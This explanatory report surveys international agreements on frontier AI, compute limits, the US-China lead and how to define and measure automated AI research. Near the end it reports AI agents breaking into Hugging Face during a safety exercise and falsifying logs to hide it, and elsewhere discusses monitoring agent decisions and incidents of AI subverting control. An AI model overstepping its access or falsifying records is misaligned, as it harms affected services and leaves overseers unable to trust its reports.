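# International agreements on frontier AI development and automated AI research

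## Frontier AI and the kinds of international agreement

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, currently the models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. As of early December 2026, no binding international agreement limits their development. Governments have signed voluntary declarations and opened talks. Britain wants the G20 group of major economies to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027, the Associated Press reported in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). US President Donald Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

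AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building AI, which has made the question more urgent. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, thinks capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee them, though the institute is not certain.

Researchers use "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) for AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work. Since 2026, however, the US government has used "super intelligence" (SI) for AI in general, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* does the same. An American official who speaks of rules for "SI" may therefore mean rules for any AI, including chatbots.

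### What goes into a frontier model

Developers improve AI with more compute (computing power), better algorithms (the methods a model uses to learn and work) and better data. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft agreement with commentary, names specialised chips and algorithms as the main drivers of progress. Data may be the tightest constraint. IFP, a think tank in Washington, notes that a shortage of data could slow progress even if AI systems did all the research. Gains in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics, might also not carry over to messier work.

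Training produces or changes a model. The developer runs data through thousands of chips, and an automatic process adjusts the model's weights, the hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question, write a program or work through a research task. The same chips can do either job, so an observer can't tell from the presence of chips alone whether their owner is training a new model or serving customers with an existing one.

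A model's weights are stored as a file. Training a model may cost tens of millions of dollars or far more, but copying the file costs almost nothing, and anyone who steals it has the model. Some developers publish their weights ("open weights"), after which anyone can run or modify the model and nobody can recall it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. A limit on new training would not remove weights already in circulation.

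### Measuring compute, and why chips are easier to count than ideas

The unit of compute is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as one addition or one multiplication. The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, which can perform about 10^15 of them per second (a one followed by fifteen zeros). Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, so suppose that a training run gets 40% of that speed. A thousand H100s then deliver:

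1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second

A training run of 10^24 FLOP on those chips takes:

10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^17) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

Epoch AI estimates that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take a thousand H100s about 116 days. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That would take a thousand H100s more than five years, or a hundred thousand of them 19 days. Because chips differ in speed, people who write rules usually convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power.

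FLOP measure the computation used to train a model, though, and the same amount produces more capable models every year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and the model scores about 126 on Epoch's index of general capability. Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in November 2025, took about a fifth of that compute and scores 145. Not all of the difference comes from algorithmic progress in the strict sense, meaning better methods that yield the same capability from less compute. "Thinking" models also use more compute on each answer, and developers in general can train on the outputs of someone else's stronger model (distillation). Whatever the cause, a limit set in FLOP will admit more capable models over time unless the parties keep lowering it.

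The main reason to write limits in FLOP is that chips are physical objects, which makes the limits easier to verify. Scher and colleagues argue that verification is feasible because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier development needs thousands of them. They put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so a thousand would cost over $31 million, excluding buildings and electricity. Few companies can make such chips, so inspectors can start from the manufacturers' sales. They can also identify large sites by their power consumption.

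An algorithm has none of these properties. It may fit on a few pages or in a researcher's head, and it can be emailed across a border. Scher and colleagues therefore propose policing research through interviews and whistleblowers, which are much weaker tools than a chip register. Even the register will not stay effective indefinitely. They warn that the longer states wait, the more likely it is that hardware will spread and today's supply-chain bottlenecks will loosen.

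### What each kind of agreement binds a state to do

In 1963, a few months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union made two agreements that Il Giornale's *Il freno d'emergenza dell'Ia* offers as a precedent for AI. On 20 June they agreed to set up a direct line between the two governments, and on 5 August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The two also show how widely international agreements can vary, since only the treaty restricted nuclear testing.

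A treaty legally binds each state that joins it until the treaty expires or the state withdraws, and the other parties can hold that state legally responsible for a breach. Treaties are slow to negotiate, and one on AI is a remote prospect. The United Nations has discussed autonomous weapons since 2013, and the effort to negotiate a binding treaty on them recently suffered a setback, as Goldberg reports in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*. In November 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked member states only to "begin discussions" on a framework for managing AI risk, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

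A political declaration states what its signatories intend to do, and breaking it damages only their reputation. In the Paris call for AI safety and security of November 2026, companies promise to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong, and signatories promise to disclose what frontier models can do and what risks they carry. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that neither the United States nor China has signed and that nobody has explained how the commitments would be enforced. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text but that without regulators to follow it up "it will never work" (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*).

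A declaration can gain force later. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, wants acceptance of the Paris principles to become a condition of market access, which would give companies that want to sell in those markets a strong reason to comply. So far this is only his suggestion. A declaration's aim also matters, and protecting AI is a different aim from limiting it. The San Francisco Declaration, which the United States, the United Arab Emirates and eight other countries signed the same month, commits them to protect AI technology and its supply chains, according to The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026).

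An unwritten understanding is weaker still. According to the US treasury secretary, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in November 2026 that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement.

A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other without limiting what they may do. An article in War on the Rocks (2026), a national security journal, classifies the new US-China dialogue on AI as one, because the dialogue restrains neither country's AI development and has no means of verification or enforcement. Such measures can still be useful. American presidents used the 1963 US-Soviet hotline to prevent miscalculation during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, and in 2016 Barack Obama used its successor to warn Vladimir Putin about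 election interference. Confidence-building measures are also easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European arrangement for military transparency.

A technical standard fixes how to measure or do something, but it doesn't bind a state until a law, treaty or contract refers to it. Without a shared standard, two governments can promise to stop at "dangerous capability" and mean different things. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes shared thresholds that a developer could pass only by demonstrating sufficient safeguards. OpenAI would base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but acknowledges that applying the standards will take some judgement. UK AISI is to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, according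 to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

Finally, states can set up a joint institution, usually by treaty, and give it staff, money and powers. They then accept a procedure without knowing what decisions it will lead to. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, an Executive Council governs the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. The parties can change the compute thresholds after the agreement takes effect. An AI agreement almost has to allow such changes, because a threshold fixed in FLOP soon becomes outdated. Accepting future changes is a bigger commitment for a government than accepting a fixed rule, and much depends on who has a vote.

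### Verification and enforcement

Verification gives one party justified confidence that another is keeping the rules. Enforcement covers whatever the parties do to prevent, punish or reverse a breach. For example, a breath test verifies whether a driver has been drinking, but taking away the driver's licence is a separate act of enforcement that needs a separate power.

An agreement can have verification without enforcement, or the reverse. Inspectors might prove that a state is training a forbidden model, but no government might be willing to impose sanctions. Or governments might be willing to impose sanctions but have only rumours to act on.

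In practice, agreements between rivals depend first on verification. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that holding back makes sense for one side only if it is confident enough that the other is held back too, and that shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could provide this confidence where trust is missing. The War on the Rocks article is more doubtful about verification for AI in particular, because the technology has both civilian and military uses, which makes cheating hard to detect, and because states do not like to disclose what their systems can do. The second difficulty seems harder to overcome, since better instruments may catch more cheating, but an inspection that reassures a rival may also show it something worth copying.

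### Who builds frontier AI, and the size of the American lead

Most frontier developers are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* divides Chinese developers into large technology firms (Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance) and a few startups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. Moonshot is another such startup. The six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Other states matter for narrower reasons. Britain has unusual expertise in testing AI, and its testing institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart. Making advanced chips depends on companies in Taiwan and the Netherlands.

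Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In May 2026 the US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged by about eight months, although DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two.

The details of the CAISI evaluation partly explain that disagreement. On three mathematics competitions, DeepSeek's model came within three percentage points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and has not published, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, so the private tests deserve more weight. CAISI belongs to the US government, which is competing with China, but it committed to its tests before it saw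 the results.

Claims that the gap has closed tend to rely on narrower measures. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the top American models at front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) then placed it significantly below the most recent frontier models at cyber tasks. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence calculated a gap of only 3% on the LiveBench test, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). The scores were 81.1 and 83.4, and a 2.3-point difference can't easily be converted into months.

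The latest estimates are close to the long-run average. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports an Epoch AI estimate of six to seven months, which might widen to nine, and 80,000 Hours gives six and a half. Six to eight months is therefore a reasonable working estimate for released models, though counting either side's unreleased models could change it.

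The American lead is much larger in compute than in models. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, though this figure is best read as an order of magnitude. The lead in models is only about half a year despite this advantage in chips, which shows how much algorithms, distillation and open publication also contribute.

The lead matters because it determines how long a country can slow down alone before others catch up. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, favours pacing, which means deliberately governing the speed of frontier development, with or without a halt. In a passage quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, he writes that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer.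 Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause. If China joined but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, they expect the next closest developer to catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

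## What counts as automated research

Automated AI research is any use of AI systems to develop AI, such as by writing training code, collecting data, running experiments or choosing which ideas to pursue. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) uses roughly this definition. The report came out of a July 2025 workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held with researchers, officials and staff of frontier AI companies. By this definition, automated AI research is already routine, because the companies use their newest models, often before release, to build the next ones.

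### From automation to an intelligence explosion

AI research is fully automated when AI systems run the whole process, including deciding what to work on. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. An intelligence explosion, a term the computer scientist I. J. Good used in 1964, is recursive self-improvement that keeps speeding up, so that capabilities grow extremely fast.

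Research can be partly automated without being fully automated, and fully automated without being recursive. Anthropic's AI systems do much of its research work, but the company says none of that work is fully autonomous. If AI systems ran an entire project to develop a model that reads X-rays, that would be full automation without recursion, because the model couldn't build a better successor.

Recursive self-improvement need not lead to an intelligence explosion, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Suppose that developing a new model takes a year and that each model does research twice as fast as its predecessor. If each improvement takes three times as much work as the last, the next model takes 18 months and the one after that 27. Progress slows even though AI systems are building their successors. If each improvement takes only one and a half times as much work,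 the intervals shrink to nine months, then just under seven, then about five. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. IFP notes that full automation might only keep the current trend going.

Human work can also hold progress back. If AI makes 80% of research ten times faster and people do the remaining 20% at the old speed, research as a whole becomes about 3.6 times faster. It can never become more than five times faster, however fast the AI gets. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

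A fivefold speed-up would still be enormous, so a law that applied only to fully automated research could take effect too late. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, criticised an Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that research would speed up substantially before full automation. Rapid improvement might not require automated researchers. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, describe a scenario they consider speculative, in which a model generates training data, learns from it and so gets better at generating more.

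Companies use these terms differently. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. An OpenAI post refers to "full RSI", which implies that there is a partial kind. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, noted that the post never spells out the abbreviation.

### Research on AI and research in other fields

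AI systems also prove theorems and help design drugs. This is automated research but not automated AI research, and the main proposals for limits don't cover it. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues concerns training AI models and research into AI methods. In 2024 an international group of scientists proposed a red line against AI systems improving themselves or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop the means to pace "automated AI development". IFP would even move computing power from the riskiest automated AI research to applications such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

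How much the distinction matters depends on whether skill at AI research carries over to other fields. Some participants in the CSET workshop thought it was obvious that an AI system good enough to automate AI research would be good at most other things. Others expected developers to need a lot of new data for each field, which would give governments some time between the automation of AI companies and large effects elsewhere.

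### Measures of automation

Most published figures come from the companies doing the automating. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. It also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because counting lines ignores their quality. The count also gives a line of a clean-up script the same weight as a line of a new training method.

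Staff surveys are no more reliable. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent said they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

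In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads". The share was 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The index uses a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement), which Epoch AI developed along with a list of more than sixty AI research tasks. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at level 3 does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work had reached at least level 3, and none had reached level 5.

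To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records of July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude then investigated how people and AI had done the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. The index thus depends on one Claude model's judgement of whether another led or only collaborated. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges this problem and the lack of a standard method. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic plans to embed in the company could check the ratings. Even if the ratings are right, AI leading 26% of the work doesn't necessarily make the company 26% faster, because the index measures who does the work, not how quickly it gets done.

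OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had built an "automated research intern". *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines this as a system that can complete clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including work that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company assessed its own success. It also reported that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent is an AI system that works through a task by itself. A workday here is eight hours, so agents ran for about 25 hours in total for each day that a person worked. This figure measures running time, not results. Over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

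METR, an outside evaluator, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. The estimate was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR could give only a lower limit of "at least" 16 hours, because it was running out of tasks long enough to test the model. Anthropic estimates that this length has recently doubled roughly every four months, while IFP uses about seven months, which Anthropic describes as the earlier trend. However, a model with a 12-hour estimate still fails half of the 12-hour tasks, and the tasks are tidier than real research.

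None of these figures shows whether AI is improving faster. A stricter test would be whether the rate of progress doubles and stays doubled, so that each year brings what used to be two years' worth of improvement. The evidence so far falls short of that. IFP reports that Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026, although Anthropic's own benchmarks put its Mythos models on a steeper trend. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* concludes that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration.

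This test comes closest to what governments care about, but a doubling in the pace of progress wouldn't prove that automation caused it, because progress may also speed up when a company buys more chips. A sustained change also takes months to confirm, so the test can only identify it after it has happened.

### An independent test of AI researchers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could do a research project of the kind that human researchers publish. The study used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. The questions were how to control the personas that language models adopt, and how to detect when tables of data no longer resemble the data that a model was built for. Claude Opus 4.8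 had six days for each question, with $3,000 of model use, additional credits for chips and full web access. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done nearly all of the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented machines that kept crashing, but they showed poor judgement. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but neither started again with a different approach. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software, failed in similar ways on one of the two questions, except that it used its whole budget in just over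 two days.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The team also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited Claude Fable 5's ability to do frontier AI research. Still, the reviews were so negative that bias alone is unlikely to explain them. The engineering result is also more credible because it surprised the team's collaborators, nearly all of whom had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

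Anthropic reported a very different result in April. It had agents study how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one, and gave them a numerical score to improve. In a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores. The agents closed 97%. Their work took 800 combined hours and cost about $18,000, but their method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

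The main difference seems to be whether a task has a score. If it does, an agent can try thousands of variations and keep what works; otherwise, it has to decide for itself what would count as an answer. The question is then how much AI progress depends on each kind of work. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental and therefore suits its models. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research.

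### CSET's proposed metrics

Toner and colleagues propose tracking several kinds of evidence together. They would measure general abilities that AI researchers need: completing long tasks, handling "messy" ones with vague instructions, and learning new skills on the job. They would also test AI systems on increasingly high levels of research work, from engineering to running experiments, coming up with ideas, and finally strategy and leadership. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmark for the top two levels, although research can't be fully automated until AI systems reach both. The test by Kirgis and colleagues is an early attempt at such a benchmark.

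The remaining metrics would come from inside the companies:

- how they divide research spending between staff, AI tools and compute
- whom they hire and lay off
- how large and difficult the tasks are that they give to AI systems
- whether people keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't do
- how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones
- how fast their training methods improve
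- what their researchers say about working with AI

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* adds incidents in which AI systems subvert human control. Such internal data would show what companies actually do, which benchmarks can't. But it tends to arrive late, and when the CSET report was written, companies published it almost entirely by choice. Hiring figures could lag especially far behind, because a company might reduce its researchers' role long before it changed whom it employed.

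But better data may not end the argument. People who expect slow progress can say that AI has taken over only the easy tasks, while those who expect fast progress can say that each automated task speeds up the automation of the rest. Toner and colleagues think it may be hard to detect or rule out an intelligence explosion in advance.

### What a legal definition must settle

Two governments need a definition of automated research that they would apply in the same way to the same laboratory. The definition could depend on the activity, the AI system's degree of autonomy, the purpose of the work or its effect on AI progress. Six hard cases count as automated research under some of these four tests but not others.

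| Case | Activity: is it work on developing AI? | Autonomy: does AI do most of it? | Purpose: is the aim more capable AI? | Effect: does it speed up AI progress? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coding assistant at an AI company | Yes | No | Usually | Probably, by a disputed amount |
| Automatic tuning of training settings | Yes | Yes, within a narrow task | Yes | Usually a little |
| A person approves every step unread | Yes | Yes, but not on paper | Yes | Probably |
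| Agents doing only safety research | Yes | Yes | No | Possibly |
| AI-designed chips | Only if hardware counts | Depends on the design process | Yes, for AI chips | Yes, after manufacture |
| A theorem that speeds up training | No | Possibly | No | Yes |

An activity test alone would cover every engineer at an AI company who accepts a line of code from an AI assistant. Some observers see such tools as no more remarkable than spreadsheets, and few governments would want to inspect their use. Definitions also differ on whether work on chips counts. Toner and colleagues include chip design and manufacture insofar as they improve AI, while Clymer and colleagues count only software work. A treaty that used Toner and colleagues' definition could apply to chip companies that have never trained a frontier model.

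Autonomy distinguishes an agent that works alone from a coding assistant, but trivial work can also be autonomous. Before training a model, developers choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step. Simple search programs have tuned these settings without human help for years, and many of them would not count as AI today. AI agents can now also rewrite the training code. In Anthropic's standard test of this skill, Claude Mythos Preview made a small training program about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. A sensible autonomy test would therefore measure how much of the whole research process AI systems control, not only whether one step runs by itself.

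A laboratory whose staff approve steps without reading them would satisfy a rule that required only a human signature. The 2024 red line requires "explicit human approval and assistance", but Clymer and colleagues note that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. Companies now work at a scale where people cannot read everything. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August 2026, or nearly 400 per second, and its after-the-fact monitoring passed about 50 cases a week to people. Clymer and colleagues want developers to understand how their systems are trained and tested even when AI does the work. If a law adopted that standard, a laboratory with unread approvals would count as automated.

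Purpose matters most for safety research, which many people would want to exempt. But Anthropic's experiment with weak supervisors addressed a safety problem by improving the training of a stronger model, and Kirgis and colleagues list it among experiments in model improvement. The same agents could also switch between safety and capabilities work within a day. If the law exempted safety research, companies would have a reason to describe more of their work as safety. Anthropic estimates that only about 6% of the compute it used for AI research in one week of July went to safety, so relabelling even a small share of the other work would greatly enlarge the exempt category.

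A mathematical discovery that speeds up AI training is the hardest case for any test of automated research that isn't based on effect. Suppose a mathematics system finds a faster way to multiply matrices (grids of numbers), which takes up most of the computation in training. Later models could then need less computation to train, even though nobody involved in the discovery was working on AI. A test based on effect would cover the discovery, but only after somebody had used it, and the mathematicians could not have known beforehand that the law applied to them.

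Clymer and colleagues avoid the problem of labels by defining automation by how much a company depends on its AI agents. By their definition, agents automate most of a company's research and engineering once losing the agents would hurt productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. A coding assistant would qualify if it were useful enough. But no company will test this by actually giving up its agents or laying off half its staff, so regulators would have to rely on an estimate, probably the company's own. Clymer and colleagues offer their thresholds to aid discussion, not to serve as legal triggers.

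Activity and autonomy look like the best basis for a legal definition, because inspectors could examine both while the work is under way. Judging purpose depends heavily on what the developer says, and effects show up late. Under this definition, the parties would have to accept that some discoveries made outside AI research, like the theorem, will speed up AI without breaking any rule.

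## What governments have agreed so far

No international agreement regulates automated AI research, so governments have not yet had to agree on a definition of it. They have mostly signed political declarations. Two instruments have legal force, the European Union's AI Act and a Council of Europe convention on AI and human rights, but neither limits how advanced an AI system a developer may build.

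| Instrument | Is it binding? | Does it limit development? | Does it mention AI doing AI research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 28 states and the EU (2023) | No | No | No |
| Seoul commitments, 20 AI companies (2024) | No | Only through thresholds that each company sets | No |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 27 states and the EU (2024) | No | No | Nearly: AI that replicates and adapts without permission |
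| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Yes, for states that ratify it | No, and it exempts most research and development | No |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models (from 2025) | Yes, for companies that offer models in the EU | No, but it adds duties above 10^25 FLOP | In the preamble: models that train other models |
| New Delhi Declaration, more than 80 states (2026) | No | No | No |
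| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue (2026) | No | No | The panel reports on AI agents but recommends nothing |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel (2026) | No | No | Not by name; "uncontrollable agents" are a proposed topic |
| US-China understanding on military AI (2026) | No, and it is unwritten | No, it concerns use | No |
| Paris call (November 2026) | No | No | Not in the reported commitments |

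### Declarations and company promises

In November 2023, 28 states, including the United States and China, and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration in England. It acknowledges that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The signatories committed to identifying shared risks and developing policies in response, but each government decides its own policies.

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced a stronger promise, though it came from companies. Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and four more joined later. Three of the twenty are Chinese: Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Each company promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below them. This is the closest any instrument in the table comes to a promise to stop. But each company chooses its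 own thresholds, judges whether it has crossed them and can rewrite them, and nobody can penalise a breach. The commitments don't mention automated AI research, although several signatories have written thresholds for it into their own safety policies.

Ministers in Seoul named AI that replicates and adapts itself without human permission as a possible source of severe risk. This overlaps with recursive self-improvement, but the ministers only acknowledged the danger, and China did not sign their statement.

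Later summits moved away from safety. About 60 countries, including China, signed the statement from the Paris summit of February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused. Both the United States and China signed the declaration from the New Delhi summit of February 2026, which deals mainly with access to AI and its economic benefits. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern at the G7 summit in France in June. The leaders discussed supply chains, infrastructure and the sharing of information about incidents, but their texts left out the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's own voluntary reporting framework for AI developers.

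The United States and China have both been gathering partners. The American-led Pax Silica initiative, which aims to secure the supply of chips and minerals, had 24 signatories after its June summit. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and which is provisionally based in Shanghai. Tanner and colleagues describe Pax Silica as being about supply chains and growth, and the new organization as being about cooperation on innovation, so neither looks like a natural place to negotiate limits on AI development.

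On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six American technology companies signed the White House Accord, in which the companies accept internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and it does not bind other countries.

### The two binding instruments

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it, but it binds only those that ratify it. Parties must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, though they may exempt national security. The convention also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with people's rights. This research exemption covers most of what a frontier laboratory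 does before a release, so a state could comply in full and leave automated research unregulated.

The EU AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, including American and Chinese companies. Since August 2025 developers of general-purpose models have had to document them and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. It can also order a company to withdraw a model from the EU market, but it has no power to cap training. The EU's 2026 amendments concern a separate set of duties for high-risk uses, which they postponed by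 16 months.

This threshold is already becoming outdated. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 is above it, while Kimi K2 Thinking, which is newer and scores higher, would fall below it. The Commission can still designate such a model based on its capabilities, so the threshold works as a first filter.

The Act's preamble lists models that copy themselves or train other models among the risks, but a preamble guides interpretation and creates no duties. The Act's duties apply mainly to models that a company puts on the market, so a developer that kept a model in-house to do AI research could fall outside them.

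### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly has created two bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence. It has 40 members, and its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of governments that companies, academics and civil society groups also attend. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and all 193 member states took part.

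The panel presented its first report there. Of the findings in the summary by Tanner and colleagues, the most relevant to automated research is that the capacity of AI agents for software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. Like METR's estimates, this doubling rate measures a general skill and not whether AI is speeding up AI development. The panel also warned that policymakers need scientific evidence to govern AI, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act on it. The co-chairs still declined to recommend any policies, on automated research or anything else, because they thought that doing so would politicise the panel's evidence.

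The panel estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. This five-to-one ratio is much smaller than the 16-to-one ratio that 80,000 Hours estimated for all AI computing power, which is another reason to treat the higher figure as rough. By either estimate, two of the 193 participating states own most of the hardware that a limit on development would have to cover.

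Many of the others at the meeting had different priorities. In the more than 1,500 written submissions the organisers received beforehand, governments ranked capacity-building (help for countries to develop and use AI) first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The United States took part only at the working level, and its representative emphasised adoption and economic growth. The Dialogue may also not have time to move on to limits, because its present mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027, whereas the panel has a three-year remit.

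### The road to the Washington summit

An analysis from Fudan University traces the official US-China talks on AI to November 2023, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in San Francisco. The two governments held a first round in Geneva in May 2024. American officials called it "candid and constructive", and Chinese officials described it as "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Later that year the two countries agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

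The talks had to start again under Trump. After his visit to Beijing in May 2026, China confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, 2026). But before the next summit, Stan pointed out that neither side had signed anything on AI guardrails (*The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026).

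In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. The incident gave the US and Chinese governments a concrete example of what could go wrong before the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on a formal dialogue and an "incident line". He wanted the two sides to agree next on the leading dangers, such as "uncontrollable agents" or non-state hackers, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*.

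The two governments described this meeting differently. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, Reuters, 2026) had described the planned talks as the first official ones devoted exclusively to AI since Trump returned to office. China's commerce ministry instead described a first AI dialogue held within the eighth round of trade consultations (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, Global Times, 2026).

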